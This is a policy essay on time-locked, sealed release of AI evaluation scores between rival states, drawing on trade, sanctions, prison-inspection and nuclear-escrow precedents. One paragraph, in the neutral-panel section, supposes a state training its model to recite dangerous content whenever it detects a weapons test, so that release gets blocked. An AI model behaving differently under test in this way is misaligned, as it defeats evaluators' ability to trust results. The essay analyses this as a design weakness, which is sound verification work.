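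*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates that disclosing a flaw multiplied the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. The estimate is based on records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. For a vendor with a 1% daily chance of releasing a patch, an increase to 2.5% would cut the median wait from about ten weeks to four. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. But users are exposed between disclosure and the patch, so faster patching doesn't by itself show that early publication is safer.

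A and B could use the same deadline, but their own ninety days would not give A time to repair anything. A software vendor reads the report on day 0, but A doesn't learn the score until day 90, when everyone else might learn it too. If the result is meant for the public, two dates would be better. The enclave could encrypt one copy for the two governments to open on day 90, and lock another to a drand round on day 180 for everyone else. A would have ninety days to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and could not postpone the second date. Either government could still leak the result before day 180.

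The states could also build a grace period into the lock. The enclave would prepare two ways of recovering the same key. The first would work from day 90 if a review panel supplied its shares. The second would use a drand round fourteen days later, on day 104, and need nobody's approval. A panel that objected, lost its shares or gave in to A could delay the result until then but could not stop it. This gives A and B a review period without a veto, as long as nothing in the file has to stay secret permanently.

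### Four stop rules for day 90

Some files may contain material that should never be released, so delaying their release isn't enough. Encryption allows less compromise here than a contract does. Once B has a copy of a file that can be opened without anyone's help, nobody can stop B from opening it. If opening the file requires someone's help, that person can refuse, even on grounds the agreement doesn't allow. The slow backup puzzle recommended for lost key shares would also undo a permanent stop, because B could solve it.

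The table applies four possible rules to one file that contains both the score and the model's answers. Only the fourth separates them.

| Stop rule | The score is bad for A | The score embarrasses both | An answer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state may stop | A stops it | Either stops it | Either can stop it |
| Both must agree to stop | It opens | They can suppress it | It stays closed only if both agree |
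| A neutral panel may stop on listed grounds | It opens, unless A wins over the panel | It opens, unless they win over the panel | The panel can stop it |
| The score always opens and only an annex can be held | The score opens | The score opens | The score opens and the answer stays closed |

*Either state may stop.* The enclave would give each state half of an outer key. This protects well against dangerous text, but it gives each state a veto. A could stop a score of 70, and B could stop a score of 20 that contradicted its accusations. Making them decide by day 60, before anyone can read the score, would help only a little, because A can often guess it.

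*Both must agree to stop.* If A and B hold the only copies of a file locked to a drand round, this rule applies without any extra mechanism. Either can open the file on day 90, so it stays closed only if both leave it alone. They would probably agree to leave it closed if it contained a weapons recipe that neither wanted terrorists to have. But neither can prove that it has deleted its copy, so one of them could keep the file and open it years later.

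If the file exposed a real trade secret, A would need B's agreement to keep it closed, and B could also demand an unrelated concession in return. Copies held by the depositories would prevent the two governments from withholding a result that the public was due to receive, but they would also make it harder to stop a release when there was a good reason to.

*A neutral panel may stop the release on listed grounds.* The panel would hold shares of an outer key and read the file before day 90. Whether this gives the veto back depends on which grounds are listed. Apollo's terms rule out the worst one, redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds that include "security risks", according to Mother Jones, and in a test about weapons that phrase could cover nearly everything. A narrower ground would be that a specific passage gives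 more practical help with making a weapon than public sources already do. The panel should have to identify the passage, and the states should learn which ground it used.

As with any group of key holders, a lost share has the same effect as a refusal. But this panel's members have also read the file, so they can leak it, and A would pay more for a member's account of the score than for a share of the key to a file A knew nothing about.

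A could even create a valid reason to block the file's release. Because A supplies the model, it could train the model to recite a dangerous recipe or a real trade secret whenever the model detects a weapons test. An honest panel would then be right to block the file. B could do the same to a result it disliked by putting classified facts in its own questions. Any rule that applies one decision to the whole file has this weakness.

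*The score always opens and only an annex can be held back.* The enclave would seal two files. The first would contain the score, locked to a drand round with no outer key. The second, the annex, would contain the questions, answers and other evidence, and the panel would hold its outer key. A planted recipe would then keep the annex closed without affecting the score.

METR has used a similar division for companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved what non-public information could be disclosed, and METR then wrote the public report.

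This rule can be abused too, though for smaller gains. A could keep the annex closed and say that the score of 70 came from a marking error, and B couldn't publish the answers to refute it. Or B could exaggerate what a 70 means, and A couldn't show that most of the answers came from ordinary textbooks. The panel could settle the dispute by reading the annex and announcing only whether the marking was right. The first file should include a commitment to the annex, so that nobody can alter the evidence before the panel sees it.

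Of the four options, this seems the best for A and B, because the party that dislikes the score can no longer block its release. There is also less to gain from corrupting the panel. The two states would instead argue at the start, when they decide what counts as the score and what belongs in the annex.

### Agreeing on the contents before the test

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values. Before the test starts, A and B can decide whether each one may be disclosed on day 90. If they accept every value, there is nothing left to decide in a later review. They couldn't do this with a written report, because nobody can list in advance all the sentences it might contain.

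A numerical score also carries too little information to contain a recipe or a chip design. If 101 scores are equally likely, one score conveys about 6.7 bits, which is less than a computer usually uses to store a single typed character.

Readers need context to interpret the number, and the states can agree on it beforehand too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists things that assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its access to tools, and the evaluation harness (the software that runs the test). A and B would know all of these on day 0. The program would only have to fill in the score and the number of questions completed, with no space for free text.

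B could still misuse the score by choosing what it measures. Suppose all 100 of B's "weapons" questions were really about a secret laboratory whose documents A might have used in training. B would then learn something from the score that A never agreed to reveal. Fifty such tests could convey about 330 bits, more than the length of a common encryption key. To prevent this, someone both states trust could read the questions before the test and confirm that they stay within the agreed subject. That reader could object only before there was a score, so the objection couldn't depend on the result. Limiting the number of tests would also help.

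The states might prefer to publish only "above 50" or "50 and below", which reveals even less. But a model that answers half the questions correctly on average will typically score between 45 and 55, so chance would largely decide which side of 50 it fell on. B's government could receive the exact score and the public only the band.

Testing the program on responses whose correct marks are already known can catch many marking errors before the file opens. The program could mark twenty such responses, ten of them refusals, and record in the file whether it marked them all correctly. It should run this check before loading A's model, because otherwise A could make the check fail whenever a bad score seemed likely. If the marking is wrong, the program stops and the states repair it before there is a score to dispute. This check wouldn't detect whether the test contains the wrong questions, so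 the agreement should let either state attach a written objection, which would be opened with the score but couldn't delay the file's opening.

Publishing even a correct score with no other details can do some harm, since criminals who saw a 90 would learn that A's model is worth stealing. If that worries the two governments, they can encrypt the score so that only they can read it, or give A time to improve its security before the public copy opens.

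## Would states accept losing a veto over release?

Once two governments have agreed what counts as the score, they have little left to dispute on day 90. But each must first sign an agreement on day 0 that stops it from backing out later. No two rivals appear to have done this for an AI evaluation. The nearest evidence comes from trade law, sanctions, prison inspections and nuclear disarmament, where governments have had to decide whether to let something go ahead over their objections.

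### What a state gains by giving up its veto

Suppose states A and B each have a powerful model, and each agrees to let the other test it. If both can veto release, each can hide bad results about its own model, but each is worse off when the other does the same. Automatic release removes both vetoes. A gains from this if it cares more about seeing B's bad results than about hiding its own.

Automatic release also makes A's promise more valuable to B on the day A gives it, because A can't break it later. Suppose ten models in every hundred score badly enough to alarm a rival. If A can veto release, B receives only the ninety reassuring results and has little reason to offer anything in return. B would get all ten warnings under automatic release, so it might offer something on day 0, such as relaxing an export control or holding back its own model until the result is out.

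A might reply that its silence would warn B anyway. If every state with a good result publishes it, B can treat any unpublished result as a bad one. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, the veto would be worthless and A would lose nothing by giving it up. But governments withhold results for many reasons. If 90 of every 100 results are good, and states withhold three in ten of those out of habit, then 27 good results go unpublished along with the ten bad ones. B then knows only that a withheld result has about a 27% chance of being bad. So the veto does help a state hide a bad result, largely because other states withhold results that would do them no harm.

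A lock can also help a government resist pressure at home. If the army or the company that built the model wants the score withheld, a minister can truthfully say that nobody can withhold it.

States would find it easier to give up a veto before anyone knows whose models will do badly. A state can test its own model in private, so if it is asked to sign the week before a test, it already has a good idea of whether it will regret signing. An agreement covering every model above a certain size for the next five years would include models that nobody has built yet, which states could not test before signing.

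### Why it might still refuse

A government that signs such an agreement risks an open-ended loss in return for a fairly well-defined gain. If A's model does badly, B might demand that A withdraw it, persuade other countries to ban it, or try to sabotage the data centre. A can't know on day 0 which of these responses it is risking, and it might also distrust the test.

Secrecy law may also forbid a state from promising automatic release. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the moment it exists. If the United States wrote a test of an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the questions and the model's answers could be secret before any official had read them, and setting a timer to release them to a rival could be a crime. A score alone is much easier for lawyers to clear in advance.

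Some governments don't own their country's leading models and would have to persuade or compel a private company to submit one. The argument over embedded evaluators suggests that companies will want a say in which results are released.

The easiest way for a state to object to a lock is to stay out. A state that never joins keeps everything secret, as does one that joins but never loads its weights. Baker and colleagues would treat refusal as a violation, but that deters only a state that has already joined and expects some consequence. A perfect lock might deter so many states from joining that there would be very few results to release.

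### Trade rulings that the loser could block

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 set the rules for much of world trade until 1995. When one member accused another of breaking them, a panel of independent experts wrote a report, which had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus. The losing government was one of those members, so it could block a ruling against itself.

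Under GATT, most governments that lost a case let the panel's report be adopted. Rubini (2021) says members adopted 80% of panel reports, and calls it a "miracle" that the system worked for so long. The figure probably overstates how well GATT worked, because governments had less reason to bring a case that the other side was sure to block, and panels had a reason to write rulings that the losing side could accept. Some blocked cases were important. For example, the European Community blocked two reports on its banana import rules, in 1993 and 1994.

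The United States wanted this to stop, and in 1988 Congress insisted that American negotiators press for a new system, according to the Washington economics institute PIIE (2018). The United States was also threatening its own trade sanctions against countries it accused of cheating, which gave those countries a reason to prefer automatic rulings.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, reversed the rule. Its members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winning party, agree to reject it. Members adopted a third banana ruling in September 1997, although the parties didn't settle the dispute until 2009.

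But a losing member can still delay a report by appealing, because the report has no legal force until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, should have seven judges. Appointing a judge, like other ordinary decisions under the WTO dispute rules, still requires consensus, so any one member can keep the seats empty. The United States, which accuses the body of exceeding its powers, has done so. Judges' terms began to run out in June 2017. By December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case, and a year later there were none, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

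In October 2025 the United States blocked, for the 91st time, a proposal from 130 members to start filling the vacant seats on the WTO's Appellate Body (Knolle, 2025, *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*, Reuters). TWN, a network that follows trade talks for developing countries, counted the 98th block in June 2026.

A government that loses a WTO dispute can now stop the case by appealing to a body that has no judges. Losing members have generally done so, according to IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, though they could have agreed to accept panel reports instead. There had been 32 such appeals by April 2025, according to the online encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. When a panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that some US tax credits broke trade rules, the United States appealed, sending the ruling "into a legal void" (Naidu 2026, *Into the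 Void*).

The United States isn't alone in this. The EU (2026) complained in February that Indonesia had used the same move, "de facto blocking" a final ruling. But in the same statement, the EU put off its detailed criticism of a different panel report until "an appeal instance becomes available". Some members, not including the United States, have set up a substitute that hears appeals by arbitration.

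A and B should worry less about appeals than about empty seats on the body that hears them. The WTO publishes a panel's report before anyone appeals, so the loser can stop the ruling from taking effect but can't stop people from reading it. Similarly, A couldn't use an appeal to take back a score that B had already read. Publication may be part of why governments still bring WTO cases. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from ten the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

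Key holders in a long-running agreement will resign, merge or close. If replacing one requires both governments' consent, either government can reject every candidate until too few key holders remain to reach the threshold. To prevent this, the agreement would need to name reserves at the start and let them take over without a vote.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

UN Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted on 20 July 2015, reversed a veto in much the same way. It endorsed a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Council lifted sanctions. Each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the United States and its allies feared that Russia or China would block any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated.

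The resolution therefore made the return of sanctions the default. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to pass a new resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, so one permanent member could restore them by vetoing the new resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

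Iran, Russia and China refused to accept it. They argued that the three European governments had no right to use the procedure, and in October they told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on the 18th. Russia and China had voted for the resolution ten years earlier.

A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use the procedure two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, mostly because they no longer counted the United States as a participant. The procedure became automatic only after someone invoked it, and governments could argue about who was entitled to do that, whereas a lock set to day 90 opens without anyone invoking it.

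Sanctions also depend on governments to enforce them, so a large state can weaken them by calling them void. A released score informs anyone who reads it, without any enforcement. But if B wants A to act on a bad score, such as by withdrawing the model, B is in the same position as the Council, because A can call the test invalid and the time lock can't force A to act.

### Inspection reports that need the government's consent

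In the closest precedent, governments control the release of information. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. CPT inspectors visit prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals, go anywhere inside, and interview detainees in private. The committee then sends the government a report.

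That report stays confidential until the government asks for its publication, and CPT's *Frequently asked questions* says that no government has to ask. The committee can make a public statement if a state refuses to cooperate, but that takes a two-thirds vote of its members and has rarely happened. Confidentiality is probably part of why governments agreed to let the inspectors in.

A state can give up this control by making a general request to publish all future reports. San Marino became the eighteenth to do so in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in January and February 2026, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026). That makes twenty of the 46 members. The table adds up the report's country figures for the end of 2025, before the United Kingdom and Latvia joined.

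| Group | Reports sent | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 states with automatic publication | 169 | 165 | 4 |
| The other 28 members | 350 | 331 | 19 |
| Russia | 27 | 4 | 23 |

Nearly all governments publish nearly all their reports, even when they can veto publication. Russia alone accounts for half of the unpublished reports. The eighteen states that gave up their veto seem to have used it very little, although some of their reports came out only because publication had become automatic. Three of their four unpublished reports concern the breakaway Transnistrian region of Moldova and a prison in Bender. The precedent shows that many governments will give up a veto, but they tend to be the ones their rivals would worry about least.

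A veto also lets a government choose when to release findings. In October 2026 the CPT (2026) published reports on visits to Türkiye in 2018 and 2021. By then, readers could do little for the people the inspectors had met. With a ninety-day lock, a government can't delay release until the findings are out of date.

Russia took a stronger step than refusing publication. On 30 October 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the convention that established the committee, and its departure took effect on 1 November 2026. A similar clause requiring a year's notice would let any sealed result open before a departing state was out, because a year is more than four times as long as A and B's delay. The lock would open the result even if the state had already left, but that state would not have to take any further tests.

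### A declaration that its owner opens piece by piece

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addresses a problem that sounds like A and B's but gives almost the opposite answer. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks. North Korea had good reason to refuse, because a complete list of sites with coordinates is also a list of targets, and the United States would still have it if the talks failed.

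Their scheme lets North Korea commit to the whole list of sites on the first day and reveal them one at a time. North Korea keeps the data and publishes only a short fingerprint of it. No outsider holds a key, although they call the scheme an escrow.

The fingerprint comes from a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. With four sites, North Korea hashes the details of each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It hashes those two results to get the top hash, which it publishes. To reveal site 4 later, it hands over the details of site 4, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. Inspectors redo the hashing and check that the result matches the published top hash, without learning anything about the other three sites.

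The real tree would hold a commitment for every point on a grid over the country, including the empty ones, with points about a mile apart. That makes 151,200 points for an expected 100 to 200 sites. Each commitment includes a random number, because otherwise the Americans could find the sites by hashing the words "no site here" and seeing which points didn't match. Each point is eighteen levels down the tree, so proving what is there takes eighteen neighbouring hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash is 256 bits long.

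An entry can also have layers. North Korea could first reveal that a location is a storage site, and wait until just before an inspection to reveal how many warheads and missiles it holds.

The grid helps catch omissions. If the Americans see suspicious activity at a point on the grid, they name that point, and North Korea has to reveal the entry it committed to there. If the entry describes a site, the two sides plan an inspection for later. If it is empty, North Korea has to allow a special inspection to prove that nothing is going on. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would make a complete declaration the sensible choice.

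North Korea would still control the pace. Inspectors would gain more confidence by picking sites at random, but Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea may prefer to choose the order itself, perhaps starting with sites that are already known. They want disclosures to advance along with the talks, with each side making concessions in return for the other's.

A time lock would defeat that purpose. If the talks broke down on day 60 and the two countries moved towards war, the lock would still release the target list on day 90. Under the 2019 scheme, North Korea could stop revealing sites. The drawback is that the Americans might see forty sites and never learn about the rest, though North Korea couldn't later claim to have declared something different.

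The difference seems to come from what the file contains. A list of coordinates becomes more dangerous to its owner as relations get worse, so that is when a state will want to stop its release, and a time lock would prevent it from doing so. A score is much less useful to an attacker. A full evaluation record falls in between, since B could learn from it which of A's safeguards fail and how. A time lock therefore looks suited to the score, and step-by-step disclosure to the full record.

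Other arms-control proposals are cautious in the same way. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, started from the fact that most states were reluctant to make baseline declarations at all. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a cryptographic "passport" for each warhead and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a state is within its treaty limits without revealing the sensitive data. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a scheme in which a state promises to limit its missiles and periodically shows satellites some empty silos, selected using publicly available random numbers. The state gives up the choice of silo, which is more than North Korea would have to give up,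 but its own soldiers still open the doors.

### Where governments stand on AI

Governments are some way from accepting anything like a sealed release. The US still has not disclosed its framework for testing frontier models. That secrecy needn't rule out a sealed test, since the evaluator's questions would stay secret anyway, but A and B both have to read the program that marks and seals the answers. A government that won't publish how it tests its own country's models may be slow to show a rival how it would test the rival's.

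The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel lets each government choose what to report after something goes wrong. Agreeing to exchange test results that neither can withhold would be a much bigger concession.

Researchers who study verification mostly start from a concern about secrecy. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work confidentially, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. They add that some of the technology still has to be built or properly tested, and that all of it needs guardrails against abuse. Bucknall and colleagues' mutual privacy problem also concerns what goes into a test, namely the weights and the questions. This work is much more relevant to whether a government would allow a test than to whether it would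 give up control over releasing the result.

### Terms that states might accept

None of these precedents involves testing an AI model, so any conclusion drawn from them about A and B is an inference. Still, they point towards a fairly modest first agreement.

Results could be released to the two governments only. Every state in the anti-torture convention agreed to let outsiders inspect its prisons and write down what they saw, but fewer than half have given up control over publication. The parallel is imperfect because the committee sends its report to the government it inspected, not to a rival. Still, a finding that only B's government can read harms A less than a public one, and it keeps a dangerous result away from criminals. The risk is that the two governments agree to tell no one else.

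Releasing only a score from 0 to 100 would largely avoid both North Korea's difficulty, which was with a list of targets, and the lawyers' difficulty, which is with text that nobody has reviewed. A would probably find it even easier to accept releasing less than that, such as only whether the model passed an agreed limit. The questions and answers can go in an annex under a separate stop rule.

GATT members could each expect to be the accuser in one case and the accused in the next, so they all had a reason to end blocking. Iran was the only state that faced the snapback of sanctions. It accepted that risk in 2015 in return for the lifting of sanctions, but rejected the outcome when it came. Compensation may persuade a state to sign, but a state seems likelier to keep respecting a rule if it can also expect to benefit from it.

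For A and B, this means testing a model from each country and encrypting both results so that they open on the same date. If A's test broke down after B's had finished, only B's result would come out. The depositories could prevent that by holding the key to an outer layer of encryption on each file and releasing it only when both sealed results had arrived. Either state could still stop the exchange by failing to deliver its result, but it would have to do so before seeing any score. If only A has a model worth testing, B will have to offer something else in return, and A will want it on day 0.

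Governments and alliances change much less during a ninety-day delay than over the ten years that Resolution 2231 was to last. By the end of that period, two permanent members that had voted for the resolution denied that it still applied. A short delay also gives A's engineers less time to break the lock and the key holders less time to lose their shares.

The first test might have to be one with little at stake. Most of the states that now publish their prison reports automatically had already published them by choice for years. A and B could start with two old models whose abilities are already well known, and see whether the file opens and whether either government tries to stop it from opening.

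They would then have to decide whether to put a new model through the same process, and each could still withdraw at that point. Russia stayed in the anti-torture convention for decades while keeping most of its reports secret, so membership was only a small burden, but it still left. B has more leverage over A if A would lose something it values by leaving, such as the right to see B's next score.
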